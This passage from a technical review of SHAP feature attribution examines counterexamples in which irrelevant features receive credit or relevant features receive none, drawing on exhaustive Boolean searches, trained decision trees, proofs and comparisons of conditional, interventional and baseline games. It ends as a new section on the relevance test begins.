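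The average output is 13/4 with no features fixed, 4 with x1 fixed, 9/2 with x2 fixed and 4 with both fixed. Feature 1 adds 3/4 if it enters first and −1/2 if it enters second, so its score is the average, 1/8. Feature 2 adds 5/4 if it enters first and 0 if it enters second, so its score is 5/8. Both scores are positive, but feature 2, which is irrelevant, gets five times the credit of feature 1, which is relevant. As before, this example matters only if the outputs are real quantities and not class labels.

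### Which issues imply which?

Some of the conditions imply others. I2 implies I1, because a score that is larger than another in absolute value can't be 0. I5 implies I2, because a classifier that isn't constant has at least one relevant feature, and that feature ranks below the irrelevant one at the top. I4 implies I1, I2 and I3. I7 implies I2 and I6, and I6 implies I1.

I8 implies I4 for every Boolean classifier. The scores add up to the prediction minus the average output, which can't be 0 unless the classifier is constant, so at least one feature has a nonzero score. Under I8, that feature must be irrelevant. With numeric classes, the prediction can equal the average, so the implication also requires assuming that some feature is irrelevant. I8 also implies I5 unless two irrelevant features tie for first place. It rules out I6 and I7 because a relevant feature with a score of 0 can't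 have the same sign as another feature.

Most of the reverse implications fail, as the examples so far demonstrate.

| Function and instance | Scores of irrelevant features | Scores of relevant features | Issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selector function at (1,0,1) | 1/8 | −1/4, −3/8 | I1 |
| Selector function at (1,1,1) | none | 0, 3/8, 1/8 | I3 |
| x1 AND (x2 OR x3) at (0,0,1) | −1/24, 1/12 | −5/12 | I1, I6 |
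| I4 function at (0,0,1,1) | 1/12 | −1/8, −1/3, 0 | I1, I2, I3, I4 |
| I5 function at (1,1,1,1) | 11/64 | −23/192 (three times) | I1, I2, I5 |
| Classes 0, 4 and 5 at (1,1) | 5/8 | 1/8 | I1, I2, I5, I6, I7 |
| Classes 0, 3 and 4 at (1,1) | 1/2 | 0 | I1, I2, I3, I4, I5, I8 |

For Boolean classifiers, every issue except I3 implies I1, so a count of I1 includes both instances where the ranking is sound and instances where an irrelevant feature ranks first. I2 is a better measure of how often the ranking misleads, because it covers every case of I4, I5, I7 and I8.

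## How general are the failures?

A few hand-built functions could be oddities. To test for this, Huang and Marques-Silva's *Inadequacy* paper reports a search of every Boolean function of four features for I1 to I4. They then looked for I1 and I2 in circuits trained on data. Later papers by the same group cover functions of any size and models with numeric outputs.

### All functions of four features

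A Boolean function of m features has a truth table with 2^m rows, each with output 0 or 1, so there are 2^(2^m) such functions. Four features give 65,536 functions with 16 instances each, or 1,048,576 instances in total. Five features would give about 4.3 billion functions, so an exhaustive search quickly becomes impractical.

For each instance, the search computed the exact scores from the truth table and worked out which features are relevant.

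| Issue | Functions with at least one case | Share of all functions | Total cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| I1 | 65,320 | 99.67% | 781,696 |
| I2 | 40,448 | 61.72% | 105,184 |
| I3 | 7,800 | 11.90% | 43,008 |
| I4 | 2,592 | 3.96% | 5,728 |

The percentages are shares of functions, and a function counts if at least one of its 16 instances shows the issue. They don't measure how likely a particular prediction is to have a misleading explanation.

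The last column is closer to that, but its unit varies. The paper doesn't define what counts as a case, though its results for trained circuits show this for I1 and I2. For I1, a case is one irrelevant feature with a nonzero score at one instance, so an instance can supply several cases, and the average is about 0.75 cases per instance. For I2, a case is an instance, so an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one at 10.0% of all instances. The unit for I3 and I4 is unclear, but I3 occurs at no more than 4.1% of instances and I4 at no more than 0.5%.

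I2 occurs in 61.72% of the functions, but in those functions it affects an average of only 2.6 of the 16 instances. If every instance independently had a 10% chance of I2, about 82% of functions would have at least one case.

More severe errors are rarer. Huang and Marques-Silva found just over 1,500 instances, about 0.15% of the total, where every irrelevant feature outranks every relevant one.

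I1 is nearly universal because ordinary functions have it. With only two features, it affects 8 of the 16 possible functions, namely AND, OR and their variants with negated inputs or outputs. The 216 four-feature functions without I1 include the two constants and the parity functions, which output 1 when an odd number of some chosen features are 1. Parity functions lack I1 because every chosen feature belongs to the function's only rule and the other features are null players.

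### Why the four-feature rates do not extend to larger functions

These rates can't be extrapolated to functions with more features. I1, I2 and I4 all require an irrelevant feature, and a short calculation (not in the paper) shows that such features become rare as the number of features grows if every function is equally likely.

If a fair coin toss sets each output of a random function of n features, then at any instance, changing feature i alone changes the prediction with probability 1/2. If the prediction changes, {i} is a CXp, so feature i is relevant.

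Feature i can also be relevant because it belongs to a CXp of two features. The pair {i,j} is a CXp if changing i alone or j alone leaves the prediction as it is, but changing both alters it. If changing i alone has no effect, the outputs after changing j alone and after changing both are two independent coin tosses, and one of their four combinations makes {i,j} a CXp. So for each of the n − 1 other features j, the probability that {i,j} is not a CXp is 3/4.

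To be irrelevant, feature i must avoid all of these cases, so

probability that i is irrelevant ≤ 1/2 × (3/4)^(n−1).

The expected number of irrelevant features per instance is at most n times this bound. For n = 4 the limit is 0.84, which is consistent with the average of 0.75 cases of I1 in the search. For n = 20 it is 0.042, so at most about 4% of instances have any irrelevant feature. For n = 30 the limit on that share is below 0.4%.

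As the number of features grows, the share of affected predictions must fall towards 0, but the share of functions with at least one affected instance need not, because a function of 20 features has over a million instances.

The problem may still occur in practice. Training favours functions with a simple structure, which a random function lacks. In a small decision tree, for instance, many features have no effect once a few others are known, so irrelevant features are common. A failure rate averaged over all functions, whether high or low, is therefore a poor guide to the rate among trained models.

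### Circuits trained on data

Huang and Marques-Silva also used six datasets with Boolean features from the Penn Machine Learning Benchmarks, a public collection. They trained a decision tree on each dataset, with no path testing the same feature twice. They converted each tree into a d-DNNF circuit, a restricted form of Boolean circuit for which exact SHAP scores take polynomial time to compute. They examined every possible input to each circuit.

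| Dataset | Features | Instances | Cases of I1 | Instances with I2 | Share with I2 | Share with a misplaced irrelevant feature in the top ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| corral | 6 | 64 | 96 | 16 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| mux6 | 6 | 64 | 118 | 38 | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| 3of9 | 9 | 512 | 2,336 | 290 | 56.6% | 30.9% |
| xd6 | 9 | 512 | 2,256 | 288 | 56.3% | 45.7% |
| mof3710 | 10 | 1,024 | 2,872 | 32 | 3.1% | 0.0% |
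| par5+5 | 10 | 1,024 | 2,461 | 331 | 32.3% | 0.0% |

The top ranks are the first two for the six-feature datasets and the first three for the others. A feature in these ranks counts as misplaced if a relevant feature ranks below it.

Across the six circuits, 995 of 3,200 instances (31%) have I2, three times the rate among all four-feature functions. None of the circuits has a case of I3 or I4, so no relevant feature scores exactly 0.

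The failure rates vary widely across functions, and so does where the errors appear in the ranking. In mux6, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one for most instances but never reaches the top two, so someone who checked only those two would miss the error. In xd6, irrelevant features take at least two of the top three places for 25.8% of instances.

Huang and Marques-Silva write that every dataset has relevant features among the lowest ranks, irrelevant features among the highest, or both. This is not true of mof3710, for which they report a rate of 0 for both problems.

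They single out the xd6 instance (0,0,0,1,0,1,0,0,0), which has prediction 0. Feature 5 ranks first, but the irrelevant features 6 and 4 come next, ahead of six relevant features. The same pattern appears in the function

(x1 AND x2 AND x3) OR (x4 AND x5 AND x6) OR (x7 AND x8 AND x9).

Here a prediction of 0 requires at least one 0 in each group of three features. The only 0 in the middle group is x5, so every rule includes feature 5. The other two groups are all zeros, and one zero from each is enough, so there are nine rules, each adding one of features 1 to 3 and one of features 7 to 9.

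The exact scores for this function round to −0.281 for feature 5, +0.076 for each of features 4 and 6, and −0.034 for each of the other six. Features 1, 2 and 3 are interchangeable, so they share the credit for ruling out their group. Features 4 and 6 have the value 1, which makes the middle group more likely to output 1 while x5 is unknown. The scores for features 1, 2 and 3 and for features 4 and 6 don't depend on the function being unusual.

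The par5+5 dataset shows that a trained model can have failures that are absent from the function that generated its data. The class is the parity of five features, and the other five have no effect on it. For the exact parity function, the average output stays at 1/2 until all five relevant features are known. Each of these therefore has a Shapley value of 1/10 or −1/10, and each irrelevant feature has a value of 0, so the values match relevance exactly. But the trained tree used all ten features and had 331 instances with I2, so it can't have learned the exact function.

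Huang and Marques-Silva's *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* examines five decision diagrams built from other datasets. The diagrams test features in a fixed order and allow features and classes with more than two values. In three of them, I2 occurred at 23 of 200 instances (11.5%), 49 of 200 (24.5%) and 22 of 66 (33.3%). The paper also reports cases with nine features in which a relevant feature scores 0, so I3 is not confined to very small functions.

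These results are the best evidence here that the problem affects trained models, but the models are small trees and diagrams. The scores also average equally over all combinations of feature values, including some that might never occur in real data. The results don't show how often the problem occurs in large models or on the inputs users submit.

### Proofs for any number of features

The search left open whether the failures occur only in very small functions. In the *Refutation* paper, Huang and Marques-Silva prove that they don't.

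| Issue | Numbers of features covered by the proof |
|---|---|
| I1 | every n ≥ 3 |
| I2 | every n ≥ 4 |
| I3 | every odd n ≥ 3 |
| I4 | every even n ≥ 4 |
| I5 | every n ≥ 4 |
| I7 | every n ≥ 7 |

The gaps for I3 and I4 are easy to fill. Adding a feature that the function ignores changes neither the rules nor the other features' scores, so any example with n features can be extended to one with n + 1.

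The same step extends any single example to every larger number of features, so the existence of large examples is unsurprising. The constructions in the proofs are more informative, since they can use all the features and allow many choices of function.

The construction for I1 starts with two different non-constant functions g and h of the same n − 1 features, such that h outputs 1 whenever g does. A new feature n switches between them:

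- If x_n = 0, the output is g.
- If x_n = 1, the output is h.

We now choose an input to the original features for which h outputs 0, and set x_n = 1. Since h outputs 0, g must too, and the prediction is 0. We have to show that feature n is irrelevant but has a nonzero score.

Suppose a set of fixed features includes feature n and guarantees the prediction. The output is h when x_n = 1, so h must be 0 on every input that matches the other fixed values. Then g is also 0 on those inputs, so the prediction is still guaranteed when x_n is free. Feature n can therefore always be dropped, so it belongs to no AXp and is irrelevant.

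**The score.** Take any coalition S without feature n. While x_n is free, the average output is halfway between the average of g and the average of h over the inputs that match S. Fixing x_n = 1 leaves only the average of h. Feature n therefore adds

1/2 × (average of h − average of g).

This is never negative, because h is 1 wherever g is 1. For the empty coalition it is positive, because h is also 1 on at least one input where g is 0. The empty coalition has weight 1/n, so the total score is positive.

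With g = x1 AND x2 and h = x1, this construction gives the earlier function x1 AND (x2 OR x3). At (0,0,1), feature 3 is irrelevant but has a Shapley value of 1/12.

The proof allows the score to be very small. Suppose h differs from g on only one input, and that input is the opposite of the instance in every original feature. Feature n then changes the average only if it enters first, and its score is 1/(n × 2^n), or about 0.0001 for ten features. This still counts as I1, although no one would take such a small score to mean that the feature is important.

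The construction for I3 is the switch described earlier between two copies of a function. The construction for I4 adds another feature, which is irrelevant but has a nonzero score. For I2, two new features control which extra inputs have output 1, and the irrelevant one always outranks the relevant one. In a variant with at least seven features, both have positive scores, which is an example of I7.

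Huang and Marques-Silva also derive lower bounds on the number of affected functions. For I1 the bound is 2^(2^(n−1)) − n − 3. This grows extremely fast, but the total number of functions grows much faster, so the bound is only about 1/2^(2^(n−1)) of the total. With four features, the bound for I1 is 249 functions, whereas the search found 65,320. The bound for I2 is one function, against 40,448 found, and the bound for I4 is two, against 2,592 found.

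The paper describes these bounds as loose and leaves the distribution of affected functions to future work. The proofs show that failures occur at arbitrarily large sizes, but not how often a learning algorithm produces an affected function or how many of a trained model's predictions are affected.

### An irrelevant feature that outranks nine relevant ones

The construction for I5 extends the earlier four-feature example, in which an irrelevant feature ranks first. The function has m features and outputs 1 exactly when x_m = 1 and exactly one of the other features is 0. The prediction is 0 at the instance where every feature is 1.

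As in the four-feature case, feature m is irrelevant and all the others are relevant.

Suppose j of the first m − 1 features are still free. With x_m = 1 fixed, j of the 2^j remaining inputs have output 1, so the average is j/2^j. With x_m free, the average is half that. Feature m therefore adds j/2^(j+1) when it enters. In a random order, each value of j from 0 to m − 1 is equally likely, so the score is

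(1/m) × [0 + 1/4 + 2/8 + … + (m − 1)/2^m] = (1/m) × [1 − (m + 1)/2^m].

Huang and Marques-Silva give an equivalent formula in their proof. For the relevant features they show only that the scores are smaller in absolute value, but the exact scores follow from efficiency. The function outputs 1 on m − 1 of its 2^m inputs, so all the scores must add up to −(m − 1)/2^m. By symmetry, the relevant features share what remains equally, and each gets

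−1/2^m − (score of feature m)/(m − 1).

| Features | Score of the irrelevant feature | Score of each relevant feature | Ratio of absolute values | Share of inputs with output 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.172 | −0.120 | 1.4 | 18.8% |
| 6 | 0.148 | −0.045 | 3.3 | 7.8% |
| 10 | 0.099 | −0.012 | 8.3 | 0.9% |
| 20 | 0.050 | −0.0026 | 19.0 | 0.002% |

The ranking error grows with the number of features. With ten features, the irrelevant one gets more than eight times as much credit as each of the nine relevant ones, even though changing any of those nine would change the prediction.

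The last column is a reason for caution. The ten-feature function outputs 1 on only nine of 1,024 inputs, each of which differs from the instance in one feature. The example proves that the error can be arbitrarily large relative to the relevant features' scores, but a trained model is unlikely to behave like this at a typical input.

### Two trees that agree on the instance

When outputs are numeric, it can be even easier to see that the credit depends on inputs far from the instance. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* uses a decision tree with three features, where x1 and x2 are 0 or 1 and x3 is 0, 1 or 2. If x1 = 1, the output is 1. If x1 = 0, the output is 4 at (0,0,1), 7 at (0,1,1) and 0 otherwise.

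The critics illustrate the tree with a college that predicts how many extracurricular activities a student will take up. Feature 1 records whether the student is an honours student, feature 2 whether the household is urban, and feature 3 whether the subject is humanities, arts or sciences. For the instance (1,1,2), an honours science student from an urban household, the tree predicts one activity. The only rule is IF x1 = 1 THEN the prediction is 1.

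To see what determines the scores, write a for the output at (0,0,1) and b for the output at (0,1,1).

| Features held fixed | Average output | With a = 4 and b = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| none | (6 + a + b)/12 | 17/12 |
| {2} | (3 + b)/6 | 5/3 |
| {3} | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| {2,3} | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| any set with feature 1 | 1 | 1 |

The Shapley formula then gives these scores:

- Feature 1: (18 − a − 2b)/36
- Feature 2: (b − a)/36
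- Feature 3: −(a + 2b)/36

With a = 4 and b = 7, the scores are 0, 1/12 (about 0.083) and −1/2. The honours status alone guarantees the prediction but gets no credit, and the subject ranks first. All the credit goes to irrelevant features, so this is a case of I8. The critics found no such case among the Boolean functions of four features.

They compare this tree with a second one that differs only in a and b, the predictions for arts students who are not honours students. In the second tree, feature 1 ranks first. For example, setting a = 0 and b = 3 gives features 1, 2 and 3 scores of 1/3, 1/12 and −1/6. The rule and the predictions for honours students are the same in both trees, but the ranking changes from 3, 2, 1 to 1, 3, 2.

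The scores change because they explain the gap between the prediction and the average output, and that gap has changed. The average is 17/12 with the first pair of values and 3/4 with the second, so a prediction of 1 goes from below average to above average. A defender could point this out, but someone who asks why the model predicts one activity for this student would still get a score of 0 for the only feature that determines that prediction.

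### Regression models

The number of activities is a real quantity, so the earlier objection about arbitrary class labels is weak against this example. The same paper gives a regression tree (a model that predicts a number) with only two features. Its output is 1 if x1 = 1, −1/2 at (0,0) and 3/2 at (0,1). At (1,1), the only rule uses feature 1.

The tree's outputs are those of the earlier example with classes 0, 3 and 4, halved and then reduced by 1/2. The average is now 3/4 with nothing fixed, 1 with x1 fixed and 5/4 with x2 fixed. The scores are half as large, at 0 for feature 1 and 1/4 for feature 2. The tree is therefore not independent evidence, but it shows that the example makes sense when the outputs are quantities.

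An exact score of 0 is a coincidence in a model with real-valued outputs. If the output for x1 = 1 were c instead of 1, feature 1 would score (c − 1)/2, which is 0 only at c = 1. The ranking error is more robust, because feature 2 still scores 1/4 and so outranks feature 1 for every c between 1/2 and 3/2.

The example also depends on how close two outputs must be to count as the same. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* allows outputs of a regression model to differ by up to a chosen tolerance, which it sets to 0 for this tree. With a tolerance of 1/2, an output of 3/2 would count as the same as 1. Fixing x2 = 1 would then also guarantee the prediction, making feature 2 relevant. Feature 1 would still be relevant with a score of 0, but an irrelevant feature would no longer have a nonzero score.

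### Continuous models

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, show that the failures also occur in regression models that are Lipschitz-continuous, so they do not require the jumps between outputs that trees make. A model is Lipschitz-continuous if there is a constant C such that the difference between two outputs is never more than C times the distance between the inputs. Researchers use this property to study robustness because it limits how much a small change to the input can affect the output.

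One way to see that continuity doesn't help is to fill in the regression tree between its four inputs. Let x1 and x2 take any value from 0 to 1, and let

f(x1, x2) = x1 + (1 − x1)(2x2 − 1/2).

This function has the same outputs as the tree at the four corners and no jumps between them. Its steepest slope is 2.5, at (0,0), so it is Lipschitz-continuous with C = 2.5. At (1,1), fixing x1 = 1 still guarantees an output of 1, while fixing x2 = 1 lets the output vary between 1 and 3/2, so feature 1 is still the only relevant feature.

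The scores also remain 0 and 1/4. The function is linear in each feature separately, so averaging a feature evenly over the range from 0 to 1 gives the same result as averaging over its two endpoints. The averages are therefore again 3/4, 1, 5/4 and 1.

The same method works for every Boolean function. The selector function, for example, becomes x1 × x2 + (1 − x1) × x3. If a function has the same output at every corner that matches some fixed values, it also has that output everywhere between those corners, so the rules stay the same. The averages also stay the same, so every Boolean counterexample has a continuous version with identical scores and relevant features.

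A stricter limit on the slope wouldn't exclude these cases, because dividing all the outputs by 100 also divides C and the scores by 100 but leaves the ranking and the exact rules unchanged. With a fixed positive tolerance, however, shrinking the outputs enough makes them all count as the same, and then no feature is relevant.

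## Does the fault lie with the Shapley value or with the game it is applied to?

The Shapley formula takes a game as input, so a misleading score could come from how the formula divides credit or from the game itself. One way to tell which is responsible is to keep the expected-value game and change the formula.

The errors in the selector function's SHAP scores do not come from the Shapley value's particular weights. At (1,0,1), adding feature 3 to a coalition sometimes raises the average output and never lowers it, so any method that averages a feature's contributions with a positive weight for every coalition gives it positive credit. The Banzhaf index, an alternative to the Shapley value that weights all coalitions equally, gives it 1/8, the same as its SHAP score. At (1,1,1), adding feature 1 raises the average output by 1/4 for coalition {2}, lowers it by 1/4 for {3} and leaves it unchanged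 for the others. Because {2} and {3} are the same size, these contributions cancel and feature 1 scores zero under any method whose weights depend only on coalition size.

### The axioms all hold

Feature 3 is not a null player at (1,0,1), so the null player axiom does not require its score to be 0.

| Condition | Meaning | Does feature 3 meet it at (1,0,1)? |
|---|---|---|
| Null player | Fixing the feature never changes a coalition's average output | No |
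| Ignored by the function | Changing the feature never changes the output, at any input | No, because the output equals x3 when x1 = 0 |
| Irrelevant | The feature appears in no minimal rule for this instance | Yes |

For Boolean features and equally likely inputs, a feature is a null player exactly when the function ignores it. A feature the function ignores is clearly a null player. Conversely, suppose feature i is a null player, and let d be the output with x_i = 1 minus the output with x_i = 0, for given values of the other features. Fixing x_i then never changes the average output, so d must average 0 whichever of the other features we fix at the instance's values. Fixing all of them shows that d is 0 at the instance. If we free one, the average covers two settings, and d is 0 at one of them, so it is 0 at the other. Freeing more features extends this to every setting, so the function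 ignores feature i.

The axiom therefore guarantees a score of 0 only to features that the function never uses, whereas relevance depends on the instance.

The Shapley value also satisfies the other axioms in every game, but it is unique only once a game has been chosen. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, had already pointed out that the model is a different function from the one that gives each coalition its worth. The axioms constrain the worth function, but people naturally read them as guarantees about the model. Since researchers had built many different games from the same model, with very different scores, Sundararajan and Najmi called the uniqueness result meaningless as a justification.

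They also found a gap in Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness theorem. One method adds the features in a fixed order and credits each with the change it makes. It has all three properties that Lundberg and Lee required. Yet for x1 × x2 × x3 at (1,1,1), if values of 1 are rare, it gives nearly all the credit to the last feature, while the Shapley value gives each feature about a third. Only the symmetry axiom, which Lundberg and Lee had considered redundant, excludes this method.

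The critics, too, now blame the game. In the 2023 *Refutation* paper, Huang and Marques-Silva wrote that "Shapley values for explainability" can mislead. By 2026, *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* had traced the misleading scores to the function that assigns values to coalitions, and kept the Shapley value for use with a different function. The later wording fits the evidence better.

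### What to do with the missing features

If the game is at fault, a different game might do better. Valuing a coalition requires deciding what happens to the features outside it, and researchers have done this in three main ways.

| Game | Worth of a coalition |
|---|---|
| Conditional | The average output over the data, given that the coalition's features have the instance's values |
| Interventional | The average output when we set the coalition's features to the instance's values and draw the others from the data regardless |
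| Baseline | The output for a single input, which takes the coalition's features from the instance and the others from a fixed reference input |

The conditional and interventional games differ when features are correlated. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a small example. The model outputs x1, but in the data x1 and x2 are either both 0 or both 1, equally often. In the conditional game at (1,1), knowing that x2 = 1 implies that x1 = 1, which raises the average output from 1/2 to 1. Feature 2 therefore scores 1/4, although the model never uses it. In the interventional game, setting x2 = 1 gives no information about x1, so feature 2 scores 0 and feature 1 scores 1/2.

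Janzing and colleagues argue for the interventional game on causal grounds. The inputs to a program cause its output, so the effect of an input is what happens when someone sets it, which differs from what one learns by observing it. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages and approximated them with interventional ones. Janzing and colleagues argue that they should have used interventional averages in the definition.

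*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) compares the games on two models that recommend applicants to a moving company. In the data, 50% of applicants are men who lift well, 40% are men who don't, and 10% are neither male nor good lifters. One model recommends all men, and the other recommends only men who lift well. The table gives the scores for a man who lifts well.

| Game | All men: male | All men: lifting | Men who lift well: male | Men who lift well: lifting |
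|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.028 | 0.472 |
| Interventional | 0.10 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.450 |
| Interventional, with each missing feature drawn separately | 0.10 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.475 |
| Interventional, with all inputs equally likely | 0.50 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The values in every row are exact Shapley values and satisfy the same axioms. In the conditional game, a model that selects only on sex appears to rely on lifting ability as much as on sex, which could hide discrimination from an auditor.

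The problem also occurs with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but the conditional game gave nonzero scores to the other seven. If no other patient shares any of a patient's exact values, knowing any one value identifies the patient, so the first feature to enter gets all the credit. Averaging over all orders then gives every feature the same score, whichever features the model uses.

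The interventional game has its own weakness. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) points out that this game evaluates the model on combinations of values that do not represent the data. A model's behaviour on impossible inputs may be of little interest.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between interventional and conditional Shapley values depends on the application. They trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by score, and replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking, because the conditional one spread credit to correlated features that had little effect on the model. In a second experiment, they simulated a drug response that depended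 on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40, because a sparse model may pick one of several correlated genes and ignore the others. They argue that when the goal is to find such genes, a feature that the model ignores should sometimes get credit.

*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) still describes an ongoing debate about when to use each version, and adds that the conditional averages are hard to estimate.

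### Do these games rescue the selector function?

The choice between conditional and interventional averages makes no difference to the Boolean counterexamples. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that the two averages define the same game when the features are independent, as they are in these examples. That game is the expected-value game, so feature 3 still scores 1/8 at (1,0,1).

The baseline game is different. The following calculations for the selector function, which do not come from the papers, use the reference input (0,0,0) and the instance (1,0,1).

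| Features taken from the instance | Resulting input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0,0,0) | 0 |
| {1} | (1,0,0) | 0 |
| {2} | (0,0,0) | 0 |
| {3} | (0,0,1) | 1 |
| {1,2} | (1,0,0) | 0 |
| {1,3} | (1,0,1) | 0 |
| {2,3} | (0,0,1) | 1 |
| {1,2,3} | (1,0,1) | 0 |

With the usual weights for three players, the scores are:

- Feature 1: 1/6 × (−1) + 1/3 × (−1) = −1/2
- Feature 2: 0
- Feature 3: 1/3 × 1 + 1/6 × 1 = 1/2

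Feature 2 gets a Shapley value of zero even though it is in the only rule at this instance, while feature 3 ties for first even though it is not in the rule. This ranking disagrees with the rule more than the ranking from the expected-value game, which put feature 3 last.

Feature 2 scores 0 because it has the same value in the reference and the instance, so switching between the two values changes nothing in any model. Sundararajan and Najmi consider this useful because an explanation of a loan rejection can leave out age, for example, if the reference has the applicant's age. But a relevant feature gets no credit whenever its value matches the reference.

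They also prove a uniqueness theorem for the baseline game, using axioms that refer directly to the model. One axiom requires a score of 0 for any feature that the model ignores. The scores of −1/2, 0 and 1/2 satisfy these axioms too, so stating the axioms about the model instead of the game does not make the scores agree with the rules.

One might suspect that (0,0,0) is simply a bad reference. The table gives the scores for all eight possibilities.

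| Reference | Output | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) | 0 | −1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| (0,0,1) | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1,0) | 0 | 0 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| (0,1,1) | 1 | −1/2 | −1/2 | 0 |
| (1,0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,0,1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,1,0) | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| (1,1,1) | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/2 | −1/4 | −3/8 | 1/8 |

Only (0,1,1) gives scores that match the rules. It differs from the instance in exactly the two relevant features, so choosing it on purpose would require already knowing which features are relevant.

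The last row reproduces the SHAP scores, as it should. Merrick and Taly prove that the scores in an interventional game are always the average of the scores for each reference, weighted by how often that reference occurs. This shows what would happen with a more realistic distribution than the uniform one. Feature 3 scores 1/2 for references with x1 = 0 and x3 = 0, and 0 for all others. Its score in any interventional game is therefore

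1/2 × the share of references with x1 = 0 and x3 = 0.

If such inputs are rare in the data, the score is small, but it is 0 only if they never occur.

The switch's zero at (1,1,1) is less robust, because it requires the inputs (0,1,0) and (0,0,1) to be equally common. The switch scores 1/2 relative to the first, −1/2 relative to the second and 0 relative to every other reference.

Merrick and Taly found a similar cancellation in a model of hourly bicycle rentals. The hour of the day had a tiny average score, but its score was the largest in absolute value for more than 60% of the references. They recommend checking the spread of the scores before relying on the average.

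### Comparing with inputs that have a different prediction

Merrick and Taly also propose choosing the references to fit the question. Someone whose loan application failed probably wants to know how it differs from successful ones, so the references should be accepted applications. In their lending example, the credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each had an attribution of 0.00 relative to all applications, but attributions of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03 relative to accepted ones.

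This fixes both failures for the selector function. At (1,0,1), averaging over only the four references with output 1 gives scores of −3/8, −5/8 and 0, so the irrelevant feature scores zero. At (1,1,1), averaging over only the four references with output 0 gives 1/8, 5/8 and 1/4, so all three relevant features get nonzero scores.

Computing Shapley values relative only to inputs with a different output can still give irrelevant features nonzero scores. One example is the function that outputs 1 if x2 = 1 or if x1 and x3 differ, and 0 otherwise. At (1,1,1), the only minimal rule that guarantees the output is IF x2 = 1 THEN the prediction is 1, so features 1 and 3 are irrelevant. The two inputs with output 0 are (1,0,1) and (0,0,0). Relative to (1,0,1), feature 2 gets all the credit. Relative to (0,0,0), features 1, 2 and 3 score 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Features 1 and 3 get some credit here because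 setting either one alone to 1 changes the output to 1, even though setting the other to 1 as well changes it back. Averaged over the two inputs, features 1 and 3 each score 1/12.

The ranking is correct in that case, but not in the two-feature regression tree described earlier, which outputs 1 when x1 = 1, −1/2 at (0,0) and 3/2 at (0,1). At (1,1), only feature 1 is relevant. The references with a different output are (0,0), which gives features 1 and 2 scores of 1/2 and 1, and (0,1), which gives them −1/2 and 0. The averages are 0 for the relevant feature and 1/2 for the irrelevant one, so excluding the references with the same output doubles the irrelevant feature's score.

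These games all evaluate the model on mixtures of the instance and other inputs, and credit features for the resulting changes in the output. A feature can cause such a change without ever being needed to guarantee the prediction. To rule out credit for such features in general, a coalition's worth has to depend on whether it guarantees the prediction, as in the sufficiency game.

### How the earlier criticisms differ

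In the *Inadequacy* paper, Huang and Marques-Silva acknowledge earlier reports of pitfalls in using Shapley values as explanations but write that these "do not identify fundamental flaws". This understates the seriousness of some of them. The examples of Janzing and colleagues and of Merrick and Taly also use exact scores, and a nonzero score for a feature that the model never uses is arguably a worse error than a nonzero score for one that is irrelevant at a single instance.

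The interventional game resolves those earlier examples, however, because it gives 0 to every feature that the model ignores, whatever the distribution. The Boolean counterexamples go further in that they remain under the interventional game and do not depend on correlated data.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues more broadly that applying the Shapley value to feature importance introduces mathematical properties that may not match what we expect from an explanation. It also argues that the scores do not provide what people want from explanations, according to established accounts, and advises against using the scores except in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation. Chen and colleagues reply to one part of this critique, arguing that the existence of two rival games is not a fatal flaw because each suits a different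 purpose.

The Boolean counterexamples are narrower than this critique but easier to check, because they compare the scores with one precise standard and anyone can verify the result from a truth table. But how convincing they are depends on that standard, and an exchange from 2019 shows why someone might reject it.

Sundararajan and Najmi considered the sum x1 + x2 with independent features that each take the value 1 or 2. At (2,2), the two features get different scores if they have different averages, although swapping them leaves the sum unchanged. Sundararajan and Najmi saw this as a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues thought it made sense, because the scores explain why the output differs from its average, and each feature contributes its value minus its own average to that difference.

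The same reasoning applies to any linear model. In the interventional game, as Chen and colleagues note, a feature's score is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. A feature whose value equals its average therefore scores 0, however large its coefficient. But changing that feature alone would change the output, so it belongs to every rule that guarantees the exact output. Under the relevance test, this is a case of I3, but Janzing and colleagues consider 0 the correct score.

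## Is appearing in a minimal rule the right test of a feature's importance?

All the counterexamples compare SHAP scores with relevance, so they count against the scores only if relevance is a good test of importance. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* calls scores misleading unless they are 0 for the irrelevant features and for no others, and it says the critics' earlier papers use the word the same way. By that definition, the counterexamples prove that SHAP scores are misleading. Whether the scores also mislead in the ordinary sense, by giving people false beliefs about a prediction, depends on whether irrelevant features are unimportant.

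In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva consider the objection that two measures of importance may differ without this being a problem. They reply by repeating their minimum requirement for the scores, and they use adversarial examples to make it more intuitive.

### What an irrelevant feature cannot do

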